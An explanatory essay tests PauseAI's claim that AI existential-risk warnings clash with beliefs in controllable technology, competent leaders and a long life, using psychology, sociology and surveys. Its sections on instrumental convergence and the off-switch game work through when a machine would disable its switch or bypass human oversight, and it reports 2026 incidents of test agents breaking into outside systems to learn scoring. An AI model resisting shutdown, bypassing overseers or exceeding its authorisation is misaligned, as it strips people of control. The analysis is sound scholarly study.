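# Three everyday beliefs that AI existential risk challenges: that technology can be controlled, that leaders are competent, and that one's own life will go on

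## The three beliefs and the claim made about them

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that AI systems will cause human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. In 2023, hundreds of industry and science leaders signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The UN Secretary-General and the British prime minister soon voiced similar concern, as the campaigners Barten and Meindertsma noted at the time. Many people who hear such warnings do not believe them, or believe them and do nothing. Those who give the warnings often explain this by saying that the message conflicts with three beliefs people rely on in everyday life.

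The list comes from PauseAI, a movement that Joep Meindertsma founded to campaign for a pause in AI development. It appears in PauseAI's *The difficult psychology of existential risk*, under the heading of cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs. According to PauseAI, people believe that technology exists to serve them and "can be easily controlled", that there are "smart people in charge" who will make sure things turn out well, and that they and their children will grow old. PauseAI claims that listeners who find these beliefs threatened look for another explanation for scientists' warnings, such as money from big technology companies, membership in a conspiracy or cult, or a desire for attention or power.

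The author is an advocate writing for other advocates. His or her stated purpose is to make readers more convincing and more empathetic, and the text ends with an invitation to join PauseAI. The author offers no survey or experiment to support the list. PauseAI names many other obstacles, including fear of ridicule, the technical difficulty of the subject and the long record of failed predictions of the end of the world. Some of these don't involve a conflict of beliefs. For example, a person who has heard several doomsday prophecies fail may discount the next one because of that track record.

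Scholars disagree about how to define existential risk. Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, object that the dominant school in the field defines it by the loss of very large quantities of value and not by human extinction. They argue that this definition depends on utilitarian, transhumanist and longtermist assumptions that most people do not share (roughly, that the best act is the one with the best total outcome, that humans should use technology to surpass their present limits, and that the far future has enormous moral weight). The choice of definition affects which beliefs a warning challenges. If everyone now alive reached old age but humanity permanently lost the power to shape its own affairs, that would be an existential catastrophe under the dominant definition, but it would not contradict anyone's expectation of a long life. Loss of control is a narrower idea. It means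 that AI systems act against human wishes and people cannot correct or stop them, and it is one of several routes to catastrophe. A government or a terrorist group could also kill on a vast scale with an AI system that obeyed every instruction, which would not contradict the belief that machines do as people tell them.

### The collision argument

PauseAI's explanation, the collision argument for short, has four premises:

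1. Most people hold the three beliefs.
2. AI existential risk contradicts them.
3. The contradiction is uncomfortable.
4. People relieve the discomfort by rejecting the message or the messenger.

Meindertsma describes the mechanism in *Psychology of AI doomers and AI optimists*, a dialogue with Igor Ivanov, a psychotherapist whose clients include people working on AI safety. He pictures the brain as a graph of thoughts, which a new idea can enter only if it fits with those already there. A listener readily accepts that Meindertsma will eat cornflakes tomorrow, but strongly resists the idea that flying spirits will murder them tonight, because accepting it would require changing so much else, including what they do. Both men believe in the risk, and they admit that they find it easier to see the other camp's coping mechanisms than their own.

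*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), a paper on how to mobilise the public, gives a related explanation that depends only on the belief that one's own life will go on. According to the paper, people react badly to talk of existential risk partly because of a universal tendency to avoid reminders of mortality. Someone who doubted that technology can be controlled or that leaders are competent could still react this way.

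Polls could undermine the premise that most people hold the three beliefs by showing that large shares of the public doubt that technology is controllable or that leaders are competent. Even if 80% of people held each belief, as few as 40% might hold all three, because different people may lack different beliefs. A defender can fairly reply that AI risk needs to conflict with only one of a listener's beliefs to put them off, but this reply gives up the idea that most people share one outlook.

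Whether AI existential risk contradicts these beliefs depends on how firmly people hold them and how large the risk is. Someone who thinks he will *probably* grow old can consistently accept a one-in-twenty chance of catastrophe. Someone who is generally confident in technology can also make an exception for one unusual technology. If people mostly hold the beliefs in this loose form, warnings about AI risk are in tension with them but don't contradict them.

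Researchers can test the claim about discomfort by asking listeners how they feel. The claim would be weaker if listeners reported boredom or curiosity more often than unease, or if people who held the three beliefs firmly were no more uneasy than people who did not hold them. Meindertsma himself describes a rival source of discomfort, which is that listeners feel powerless because they are not lobbyists, politicians or safety researchers. People can feel powerless without believing that anyone competent is in charge.

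The step from discomfort to rejection is probably the hardest to establish. Rejection alone proves little, because people also reject warnings that they find badly argued. Even the suspicion of a conspiracy has some factual basis. PauseAI concedes that companies often lie and that AI companies employ many of the people who work on AI safety. A supporter of the argument would need to show that greater discomfort leads to more rejection, and that rejection falls when something else relieves the discomfort. Uneasy listeners who went on to accept the warning would be evidence against the argument. Unease can also have several outcomes. Kinnvall and Mitzen (2020), in *Anxiety, fear, and ontological security in world politics*, argue that anxiety can lead to excitement or enterprise as well as paralysis. Meindertsma, too, describes people who cope by denying the problem, people who cope by welcoming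 the prospect that AI will replace humanity, and people who try to prevent it.

### What kind of belief is at stake

Each of these beliefs can be held as a background assumption, which is a belief that a person relies on in planning and acting, usually without stating or checking it. A passenger who has booked a hotel at her destination and told a friend when to come to the airport is assuming that her plane will arrive. A stated belief is what a person says when asked, and it may not match what she does. The same passenger might tell a pollster at the gate that flying terrifies her, and then board. A background assumption also differs from a hope, since she could hope for a safe landing while thinking it doubtful. Nor is it a probability estimate, which would be a figure for the chance of a crash that few passengers have in mind.

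In *The Consequences of Modernity* (1990), the British sociologist Anthony Giddens suggests that the calm and cheerfulness of cabin crew probably reassure airline passengers as much as any number of announcements about safety statistics. If so, a background assumption can rest on how the people in charge behave, and a new estimate of the risk may not change it.

Giddens also gives a reason to be cautious about inferring people's beliefs from what they do. Nobody can completely opt out of the expert systems that modern life depends on, and people strike what he calls a "bargain with modernity", which mixes deference with scepticism and comfort with fear. A passenger who must reach a funeral on another continent will board the plane whatever she thinks of the airline. Similarly, a parent who opens a savings account for a child relies on a future in which the money can be spent, but may do so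 because they have no better plan.

PauseAI's wording mixes these attitudes. "I will probably grow old" reads as a rough probability estimate, while the thought that clever people will make everything turn out well is close to a hope. The collision argument is most plausible if all three beliefs are background assumptions, because unexamined beliefs are the kind that a warning could unsettle. Polls are the easiest evidence to collect, but they record stated beliefs rather than background assumptions.

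### Older accounts of everyday assumptions

The idea that people live by unexamined assumptions is much older than the debate about AI. Colin Murray Parkes, a psychiatrist who studied bereavement and the loss of limbs, introduced the term "assumptive world" in the 1970s. Janoff-Bulman (1989), in *Assumptive Worlds and the Stress of Traumatic Events*, quotes his definition of it as a "strongly held set of assumptions about the world and the self", which people maintain with confidence and use in recognising, planning and acting. People learn and confirm these assumptions through years of experience. These assumptions are close to background assumptions in the sense above, though Parkes did not focus on listing what people assume.

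Ronnie Janoff-Bulman, a psychologist at the University of Massachusetts, drew on work with victims of crime, disease and accidents, who kept reporting that they had never thought it could happen to them. People may know that one person in four gets cancer, she writes, and yet not truly believe that they will be among them. She traced this sense of safety to three groups of assumptions, which together contain eight assumptions. The first group is that the world is benevolent, meaning that good events outnumber bad ones and people are mostly kind. The second is that the world is meaningful, meaning that outcomes follow justice or the precautions people take, and are not merely matters of chance. The third is that the self is worthy. *Structural Validity of the World Assumption Scale* (2018) points out that her theory is supposed to apply to people in general, so it needs evidence that most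 people hold these assumptions, just as the premise that most people hold PauseAI's three beliefs does.

Both lists have three items, but they overlap only partly. Janoff-Bulman's assumption of control is that people can avoid misfortune by being careful, whereas PauseAI's belief concerns machines and engineers the believer will never meet. Her list has no counterpart to the belief in competent leaders, because her assumption that people are benevolent concerns their kindness, not their skill. The expectation of a long life resembles her "it can't happen to me", but she treats that feeling as a product of the assumptions rather than one of them. PauseAI's list includes nothing about the worth of the self, since a warning about extinction does not imply that the listener is a bad person, unless the listener builds AI. Yoshua Bengio, an AI pioneer whom PauseAI quotes on this point, said that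 it is very hard for the ego to accept that one's work of decades might be dangerous to humanity.

The omission matters because self-worth was where Janoff-Bulman found her clearest result. She gave a questionnaire to 338 undergraduates, 83 of whom had lived through at least one of six events: the death of a parent, the death of a sibling, incest, rape, a fire that destroyed the home, or an accident that left them seriously disabled. Victims scored 18.40 on self-worth, compared with 21.27 for the others. They also saw the impersonal world as less benevolent (17.17 compared with 18.41). Male victims believed in chance more than other men did, while female victims believed in it less than other women did. Victims and non-victims did not differ significantly on controllability, the closest assumption in her scheme to a belief in control over technology. The study compared students at a single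 moment, often years after the event, so it cannot show that the events changed anyone's assumptions, but it gives some reason to doubt that all basic assumptions are equally easy to shake.

Giddens (1991), in *Modernity and Self-Identity*, comes closer to PauseAI's subject matter. He connects an infant's trust in its caretakers with "ontological security", a basic confidence in the continuity of oneself and one's surroundings. This early trust forms a "protective cocoon", which "brackets out" possible events that would paralyse anyone who thought about them seriously. ReviseSociology's *Giddens* (2016), a study guide, lists four questions that everyone must answer in the course of living, though not by reasoning: existence, the finitude of human life, the experience of other people, and the continuity of self-identity. Finitude corresponds to the expectation of growing old. The four questions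 don't cover technology or leadership, but Giddens discusses both elsewhere as trust in expert systems.

Giddens also wrote about global catastrophe. He saw massively destructive war, ecological disaster, economic collapse and totalitarian superstates as already an unavoidable part of modern experience. People lived with these dangers by setting them aside in practice. In a passage quoted by Carrigan (2014) in *No of course the roof won't cave in*, he describes the cocoon as a sense that the threat is unreal, rather than a firm conviction of safety. This suggests a different outcome from the one the collision argument predicts. A person inside the cocoon has no need to call the scientists liars or cultists, and can sincerely tell a pollster that the danger is real and still go to work as usual the next morning.

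### Events and forecasts

Janoff-Bulman's theory is about events that have already happened. She argues that people resist changing their basic assumptions. They notice and remember what fits those assumptions, and discount or misremember what does not. A traumatic event overcomes this resistance because it is too vivid and powerful to dismiss, whereas people fit mildly conflicting information into the views they already have.

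Existential risk from AI is a forecast about systems that may not exist yet, and people encounter it through arguments rather than experience. On Janoff-Bulman's account, people should be able to discount such information fairly easily. Her theory therefore helps explain why warnings often fail, but it gives less support to the premise that they cause distress, because people do not need to defend assumptions that a warning never strains.

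Denying something that has happened also differs from denying a forecast. A widow who cannot at first take in her husband's death is slowing her acceptance of a fact. Janoff-Bulman regards this pacing as useful, and says it is strongest just after the event and fades as the person rebuilds her picture of the world. Someone who rejects a forecast may be avoiding a painful truth, or the forecast may be wrong.

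Ivanov gives the example of living in Russia before the invasion of Ukraine, when only "weirdos", in his word, expected a war. In the last days before the invasion, he came to understand that war was possible "with logic, but not with my heart". When it began, he felt one of the most intense shocks of his life.

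## The belief that technology can be controlled

The first belief on PauseAI's list is that technology exists to serve people and is easy to control. Someone who holds it might mean any of three things. The tool view is that machines have no aims of their own and only carry out those of their users. The off-switch view is that somebody can always turn off a machine that misbehaves. The repair view is that machines will sometimes cause harm, but people will notice and fix the fault before the damage becomes too great.

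A person can hold one of these views and reject the others. For example, asbestos has no aims, but nobody can switch off the fibres already in a school's walls. A guard dog has its own aims, but most owners control their dogs well enough.

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), thought most of the public believed that nothing can come out of a machine that people have not put into it. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) says "the man in the street" infers from this that a machine's operation is "at any time open to human interference". The English mathematician Alan Turing had noticed a similar belief a decade earlier. His *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* begins with "You cannot make a machine to think for you", which he calls a commonplace that people usually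 accept without question.

AI researchers debate the same ideas. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) collects several dozen objections to worrying about AI, with separate entries for the claims that AI can be just a tool, that we can always turn it off, and that we can reprogram AIs if we don't like what they do. Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who considers the risk undeniable, lists the objections in order to rebut them, often in two or three sentences.

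### What past technology supports

The history of machinery supports the view that technology is a tool people control. Turing observed that most commercial machines carry out one specific job with certainty and considerable speed. A washing machine does not care whether it finishes the wash. When a machine injures a person, investigators usually find that someone designed, maintained or used it badly.

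The off-switch view draws on daily experience. Escalators and lathes have emergency stops, and a household can cut the power to all its appliances. The repair view depends more on history. After two Comet airliners broke up in flight in 1954, investigators traced the failures to metal fatigue in the cabin, and manufacturers changed how they built and tested aircraft. But repair can be slow. Public health experts warned about leaded petrol in the 1920s, and the last country to sell it for cars stopped in 2021.

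Yampolskiy quotes a list of remarks that the computer scientist Stuart Russell has heard from AI researchers, including the argument that no machine has ever killed millions of people, so none ever will. This argument fails as a proof because the same reasoning would have ruled out every unprecedented disaster in history. The long record of controllable machines is still evidence about the next one if the next one resembles them, but an AI that could foresee that someone was about to stop it would differ from all of them in that respect.

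### Doubts that came before modern AI

Several scholars doubted that people control technology long before capable AI systems existed, and their doubts did not depend on machines having aims. In *Autonomous Technology*, the political theorist Langdon Winner (1977) examined the idea of technology out of control as a theme in political thought. He described "reverse adaptation", in which people adjust their goals to suit the technical means they already have. Car traffic is a simple example. Every car may obey its driver perfectly, yet a city that has built its suburbs, shops and hospitals around driving cannot decide to do without cars next year. Even if the tool view is true of each machine, that is little evidence that society is in control.

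The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that serious accidents are unavoidable in systems, such as nuclear plants, where parts interact in ways that operators cannot foresee and a failure in one part spreads to others before anyone can intervene. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a valve stuck open while a light in the control room suggested that it had closed. The operators' controls worked, but they used them to cut back the cooling water that the reactor needed, which made the accident worse.

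In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a dilemma that bears on the repair view. A technology is easiest to change when it is new, but people cannot yet foresee the harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, so many people depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

Perrow and Collingridge give good reasons to expect accidents and delay, but they do not show that the harm will be unlimited. At Three Mile Island, for example, the reactor partly melted but its containment building held. An argument for existential risk needs a further reason to think that an AI accident could be too large to recover from, or that something would actively obstruct the recovery.

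### The illusion of control is a different belief

Ellen Langer introduced the psychological term "illusion of control" in 1975 for something different, people's tendency to expect more personal success than the odds warrant. In her best-known experiment, office workers bought lottery tickets for a dollar. Some chose their own ticket and others were given one. When Langer's team later asked what they would sell the ticket for, those who had chosen wanted $8.67 on average and the others wanted $1.96, even though choosing a ticket doesn't change the chance of winning.

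Langer's participants overestimated their own influence over a chance event. Someone who trusts engineers to control AI is judging other people's skill with a designed object, and that judgement may be correct. A person can hold either belief without the other. Langer's findings therefore do not show that confidence in controlling AI is an illusion. The theory that people put more faith in progress when they feel less control over their own lives does not show this either, because it explains why people believe in progress, not whether they are right.

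### Machines that escape correction

The argument for AI risk directly contradicts the off-switch view and the repair view, and it contradicts the tool view for at least some future machines. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) quotes a 1951 radio talk in which Turing asked where humans would be if machines came to think more intelligently than humans. He mentioned "turning off the power at strategic moments" as a way people might keep such machines subservient. He did not say whether this would work, but he said that even if it did, humans should feel greatly humbled as a species.

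Wiener accepted that people might eventually be able to understand anything a machine does, but objected that they might not manage it until long after the machine had finished. He compared this to a driver whose car may hit a wall before he has seen it and reacted. A person with locomotor ataxia has healthy muscles but falls over because he cannot sense his body's position. Wiener argued that people could likewise have a working switch and not know until too late that they should use it. He imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner goes bankrupt from unsaleable stock before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

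Wiener also cited the draughts programs of his day, which could learn to beat their programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play and training. He concluded that they escaped their makers' fully effective control. They escaped only in a weak sense, since the programmer could still switch the computer off. But the example does undermine the inference he attributed to the public, because the makers had supplied the rules of learning and not the winning strategy.

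Nothing in the bottle factory resists being stopped. The stronger argument, which researchers call instrumental convergence, gives a reason why some machines would. Wiener came near it when he wrote that complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues credit the point about self-preservation to a 2008 paper by Steve Omohundro. It can be set out in five steps:

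1. Engineers build a system that selects whichever actions best promote some goal.
2. The system cannot promote the goal if someone switches it off.
3. For almost any goal, then, staying switched on is useful as a means, even if the system places no value on its own existence.
4. The same reasoning applies to acquiring resources and to preventing people from changing the goal.
5. A system that can foresee a shutdown and has a cheap way of preventing it will therefore prevent it, unless its goal gives it a reason not to.

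Russell summarizes the argument as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." Suppose a robot will deliver coffee unless someone switches it off on the way, which has a 10% chance of happening. If it leaves the switch alone, it succeeds 90% of the time. If it can disable the switch without putting the delivery at risk, it always succeeds, so a robot whose only goal is to deliver the coffee will disable it. If tampering had a 20% chance of ruining the delivery, the robot would do better to leave the switch alone. By this argument, a system with a goal has an incentive to prevent its own shutdown, but whether it does so depends on its other options and on how much doing so would interfere with the goal.

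Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher and sceptic of the risk, disputes this. In a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, he says that evolution built the desire for resources and influence into humans, and that engineers have no reason to build it into machines. He adds that engineers would have to be extremely talented, yet careless enough to leave out obvious safeguards, to create a robot that destroys everything between itself and the coffee. His point about evolution does not answer the argument, which does not assume an inherited drive. His point about safeguards is better because it challenges the fifth step. If engineers can give a system a reliable reason to accept being switched off, the incentive need not matter. Specifying that reason has proved hard. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a 2015 attempt by Nate Soares and others at best made a system indifferent between disabling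 its switch and switching itself off.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues looked for a goal that would give a machine a positive reason to leave its off switch alone. In their model, which has one human and one robot, the robot can take an action at once and bypass the human, propose the action and wait, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. If it waits, the human either allows the action or switches the robot off. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the human, but it is unsure what that is.

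In an invented case, the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. If the robot instead waits for a human who never makes mistakes, the human allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad. Waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average, so the robot should not disable the switch.

If the human instead misjudges the action 40% of the time, whether it is good or bad, the good action goes ahead with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 and the bad one with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. Waiting is then worth 3.6 − 1.6 = 2, the same as acting at once, so the robot gains nothing from human oversight.

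| Probability that the action is good | Human's error rate | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0% | 2 | 6 |
| 60% | 40% | 2 | 2 |
| 95% | 0% | 9 | 9.5 |
| 95% | 10% | 9 | 8.5 |

In the last row, a robot that is 95% sure does better by bypassing a human who is right nine times out of ten. In general, if *p* is the probability that the action is good and *e* is the human's error rate, waiting is worth 10(*p* − *e*) and acting is worth 10(2*p* − 1). Waiting is better only when *e* is smaller than 1 − *p*, meaning the human is less likely to misjudge the action than the action is to be bad.

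Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove in general that a robot paired with a perfectly rational human never loses by waiting, and strictly gains if it thinks the action could be either good or bad. Their fallible human does less harm than the one in the table, because he errs mostly when little is at stake. But the robot will still bypass him if it is confident enough and he is unreliable enough. Their example is a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any pattern of machine beliefs and human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on five statistics.

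This is awkward for the off-switch view, because the more certain a machine becomes, the more reliable people must be for it to have a reason to defer to them. Bypassing a human is sometimes right, as in the toddler example, and if the machine's 95% estimate is accurate, the human is better off being ignored. The danger is a machine that is confident but mistaken about what people want. The switch exists for that case, but the machine's own calculation favors bypassing it.

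A perfectly rational human may not be enough either. The original game assumes that the human knows everything the machine knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption and gives an example about deleting files. The human knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the AI knows whether the code it has is in the old or new style. All four combinations are equally likely. Old code is worth +3 on version 1.0 and −1 on version 2.0, where it fails harmlessly. New code is worth +5 on version 2.0 and −5 on version 1.0, where it crashes the machine.

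If the AI always asks first, the human's best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, for an average of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the AI runs old code without asking and asks only about new code. The human makes no mistakes, and the AI wants only what she wants, yet the best arrangement leaves her out of some decisions. Garber and colleagues also show that obvious remedies, such as giving the human more information or the AI less, can backfire by making it optimal for the AI to defer less often.

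These models describe idealised machines that calculate expected values and, in the two games just described, already aim at the human's good. Developers do not build today's AI systems by solving such games, so the results do not show how often a current system would avoid shutdown. They do show that having a switch is not enough for control, which also depends on the machine's goals and on what the person at the switch knows.

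### What AI experts believe

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field (2025) tested how far experts share these doubts. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, and received 111 responses (about 10%). Participants rated their familiarity with various technical concepts. Before and after reading a short passage about AI, they also rated their agreement with nine statements, which Field based on interviews with AI researchers and on Yampolskiy's scheme of objections.

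The answers fell into two clusters. People who thought future AIs would be tools without goals also tended to think we can always turn them off and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. Field calls this the "AI as controllable tool" perspective. People with the "AI as uncontrollable agent" perspective expected advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and thought technical researchers should worry about catastrophic risks.

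The first column of figures below shows the share of all experts who agreed with each statement. The other columns show each group's average rating, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Share agreeing | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| We can always turn off AIs if they behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
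| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |

Only about a third of these experts accepted the off-switch view, and even academics and industry staff scored slightly below the midpoint on it. The groups hardly differed on whether self-preservation drives will emerge, but they differed far more on whether people could switch the system off anyway. This suggests that instrumental convergence itself is not the main point of dispute. Industry staff were the most inclined to see AI as a tool but were less confident than academics about turning it off, so the two views are distinct in practice as well as in logic.

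Field thinks much of the scepticism comes from not knowing the safety literature. Of the participants, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name, and 21% knew it well or fairly well. Among those familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that we can always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of the rest. But people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about AI safety, so the worry may have come first. The reading passages, a small test of Field's explanation, barely changed anyone's opinions.

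The sample does not support precise claims about experts as a whole. People interested in AI safety may have been more likely to reply, and only 87 participants reached the final third of the survey. Most of the safety researchers came from the Cambridge fellowship programme that funded the study. Safety researchers made up 9.3% of respondents, and every average reported for them is a multiple of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven answered. The gap between 1.29 and 2.93 is large enough to take seriously as a sign of disagreement, but it cannot be taken as the opinion of a profession.

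### What the public believes

Public surveys more often ask who should control AI than whether anyone can. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), for instance, used a 2023 survey of 1,099 Americans to study whether trust in government and AI companies to control AI is associated with support for slowing it down. Someone who trusts neither might still think that better people could control it.

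Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, asked about something closer to the off-switch view. Between January and May 2026 they surveyed 815 people in the United States who had no background in computer science. They first asked how far people agreed that AI can influence people's opinions, that humans may come to rely on it too much, and that it may become harder to override as it advances. The average across all three statements leaned towards agreement, but it does not show how many people expected AI to become harder to override.

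Each participant then read a randomly assigned set of articles and responded to three new statements. One was that humans may no longer be able to turn off sufficiently advanced AI. People who had read about recommendation systems, such as those that suggest films, agreed less than people who had read about large language models, the technology behind chatbots. The gap was about 0.4 of a step on the five-step scale. People who had read warnings of catastrophe agreed most, by a further 0.2 of a step. Hou and colleagues designed the study to test whether humanlike descriptions of AI change people's views, and found little or no effect.

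The participants were younger than the general population and were paid to take part, so their average answer is a poor guide to what Americans in general believe. The differences between groups are more informative. If people held a settled belief that every machine can be turned off, it should not have mattered much whether they had just read about film suggestions or chatbots. Many of them seem to have had no fixed view about "AI" and to have answered with a particular machine in mind. That fits poorly with the collision argument's premise that people who hear a warning already believe firmly that technology can be controlled. Still, people who tell a researcher that AI may become impossible to turn off may live as if someone will always be able to turn it off.

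### The case for control

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, give the most developed argument that AI can be controlled in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They see AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, and they expect it to transform society over decades, much as electricity did. Their argument does not depend on a single off switch or perfectly obedient machines.

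Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish what a system can do from the power it has over the world. A highly capable model has little power until someone connects it to bank accounts, machinery or weapons, and organisations are slow to do this where mistakes have serious consequences. This gives people time to find faults while they are still small in scale. Narayanan and Kapoor also note that engineers already have many ways to control systems they do not fully understand. They can audit and monitor the systems, limit their access to what a task requires, and install automatic circuit breakers. Companies have a commercial reason to use these methods, because customers will not pay for a system that keeps going wrong.

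This is a good answer to Wiener's example of the driver who cannot react before the car hits the wall. An automatic brake can react in time, and it does not need to be as intelligent as the driver. Narayanan and Kapoor also respond to the familiar story of an AI that destroys the world because it takes an order too literally. They argue that a system that misunderstood instructions so badly would fail at minor tasks long before anyone trusted it with important ones.

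That last argument works against the worry that machines will misunderstand people, but instrumental convergence also covers a machine that understands what people want and pursues something else. Such a machine could perform well on every minor task in order to be given more important ones. Narayanan and Kapoor treat this kind of deception as an engineering problem, for which developers can build tests and safeguards. Their view depends on whether those tests still work on systems that can recognise them, and the history of electricity doesn't show whether they will.

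The slow adoption they rely on also would not prevent a loss of control that began inside a developer. A hospital may take ten years to let an AI system prescribe drugs, but the company that builds the system can connect it to tools and computer networks on the day it is ready for testing.

### The incidents of summer 2026

In July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was testing their hacking ability. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that hundreds of supposedly isolated agents had taken part. It judged that their main purpose seemed to be to learn how the test was scored. At the end of July, according to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests dating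 back to April.

In both cases, AI agents took serious actions that nobody had authorised, during testing and before any customer was involved. If METR is right about the purpose, the attack on Hugging Face also resembles the fourth step of instrumental convergence, because information about the scoring was useful for the agents' assigned task. The tool view can account for this only if it counts as a tool something that breaks into a third party's computers to achieve its user's goal.

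The incidents do not show that people had lost the ability to stop these systems. OpenAI's technical report on the attack describes how the company moved to contain its agents after working out that they were probably responsible. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly say that the isolation and configuration were poor, that engineers know how to improve both, and that testing is meant to find such faults so that they can be repaired. The delay is harder to reconcile with their view. The attack ended on 13 July, Hugging Face made it public on 16 July, and OpenAI did not identify its own agents as the likely attackers until 20 July. A week was soon enough for an attack of this size, but their view holds only if it would also be soon enough for larger ones.

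## The belief that competent people are in charge

PauseAI's second belief is that smart people are in charge and will make sure things turn out well. It combines four claims, each of which can be false while the others are true:

1. Somebody has authority over the problem.
2. Those people understand it.
3. They want to solve it enough to accept what that would cost them.
4. They can coordinate with rivals who could undo their work.

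Two ships' captains approaching each other in fog may both have authority and skill and want to avoid a collision, yet still collide because they haven't agreed which side to pass on. Relying on leaders to prevent a disaster likewise assumes that they have the authority, skill and desire to prevent it, and that they coordinate. If these four claims were independent, someone 90% sure of each should be only about 66% sure of all four (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). They are probably linked, since people who understand a danger have more reason to want to prevent it.

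Someone arguing that AI poses an existential risk needs to show only that one of these claims is false, and can do so without portraying presidents and chief executives as fools.

### The four claims applied to AI

Nobody has authority over all AI development. A company's managers can halt any system they run. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can require a developer to withdraw a dangerous general-purpose model from the European market. Neither can stop a different company on another continent from training a similar system.

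OpenAI's delay in recognising its own agents and Field's survey of experts both suggest that even specialists have gaps in their understanding. People can also doubt that anyone knows enough without thinking badly of the experts. *The Effects of Epistemic Trust and Social Trust on Public Acceptance*, a study of genetically modified food in China, discusses a Swedish referendum on storing nuclear waste at Storuman. Research on the vote found that people may trust an agency's technical expertise and still reject its plan. The psychologist Lennart Sjöberg attributed this to doubt about whether science has discovered all the harmful effects.

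Hardly anyone in power wants a catastrophe, but some leaders may not be willing to give up much to avoid one. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, leaders of AI companies are calling for a slowdown so that regulation can catch up, while President Donald Trump has resisted one because he fears China would gain an advantage.

A company may sincerely want everyone to slow down and still refuse to slow down alone. Suppose two companies each value a joint slowdown at 3 and a joint race at 1. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each company does better by racing whatever the other does (4 rather than 3, or 1 rather than 0), so both race and get 1 instead of 3. A penalty of 2 for racing would reverse this, because a racing company would get 2 rather than 3, or −1 rather than 0. But someone would need the authority to impose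 the penalty and enough understanding to detect who was racing.

### What people tell pollsters

Americans mostly reject the belief when asked about particular leaders. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 3% of adults had a lot of trust in the leaders of AI companies, 21% had some, 29% had not much, and 45% had none.

Politicians did not do much better in a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, which the Los Angeles Times reported in October. Sixty-seven percent of adults disapproved of Trump's handling of AI. About four in ten trusted neither the Democratic nor the Republican Party on the issue, and nearly two in ten trusted both equally. Only about half of each party's supporters thought their own party was better equipped to deal with AI.

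These answers don't show which of the four claims people doubt. Someone might think the head of an AI company is brilliant but greedy, and disapproval of a president's AI policy may partly reflect disapproval of the president. The 2023 survey behind *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* separates the claims a little better. On a seven-point scale, Americans' average trust in governments as a part of AI systems was 3.09, but their average agreement that governments have the power to enforce AI regulations effectively was 4.79. When asked whether the creators of large language models put safety over profits, they leaned towards no.

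A 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries found that 89% of Indians and 74% of Indonesians trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively, compared with 44% of Americans and 22% of Greeks. Most people may therefore believe their leaders are competent in India but not in Greece. If this belief were a major reason for rejecting warnings about AI, Indians should reject them more often than Greeks, but the two countries differ in so many other ways that a simple comparison could not settle the question.

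### Relying on people one does not trust

Someone who tells a pollster that she distrusts politicians may still assume that somebody would stop a dangerous AI in time. The German sociologist Niklas Luhmann's distinction between trust and confidence helps to explain this. In *Familiarity, Confidence, Trust* (1988), he used "trust" for cases in which a person sees alternatives and chooses one despite the risk of disappointment, as when she buys a used car. If the car breaks down, she may regret her choice. With "confidence", she doesn't consider alternatives, and if she is disappointed she blames someone else, as a pedestrian hit by a car blames the driver. People have confidence that politicians will try to avoid war and that passing cars will stay on the road, partly because the opposite is rare and partly because they do not know what else to do.

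The thought that "someone would stop it" is usually closer to general confidence than to trust in a particular person, since few people who have it could name the official they are counting on. A poll can easily miss this kind of background assumption. *Healthy distrust in AI systems* (Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues, 2025) describes a philosophical view that people notice such trust only in a crisis.

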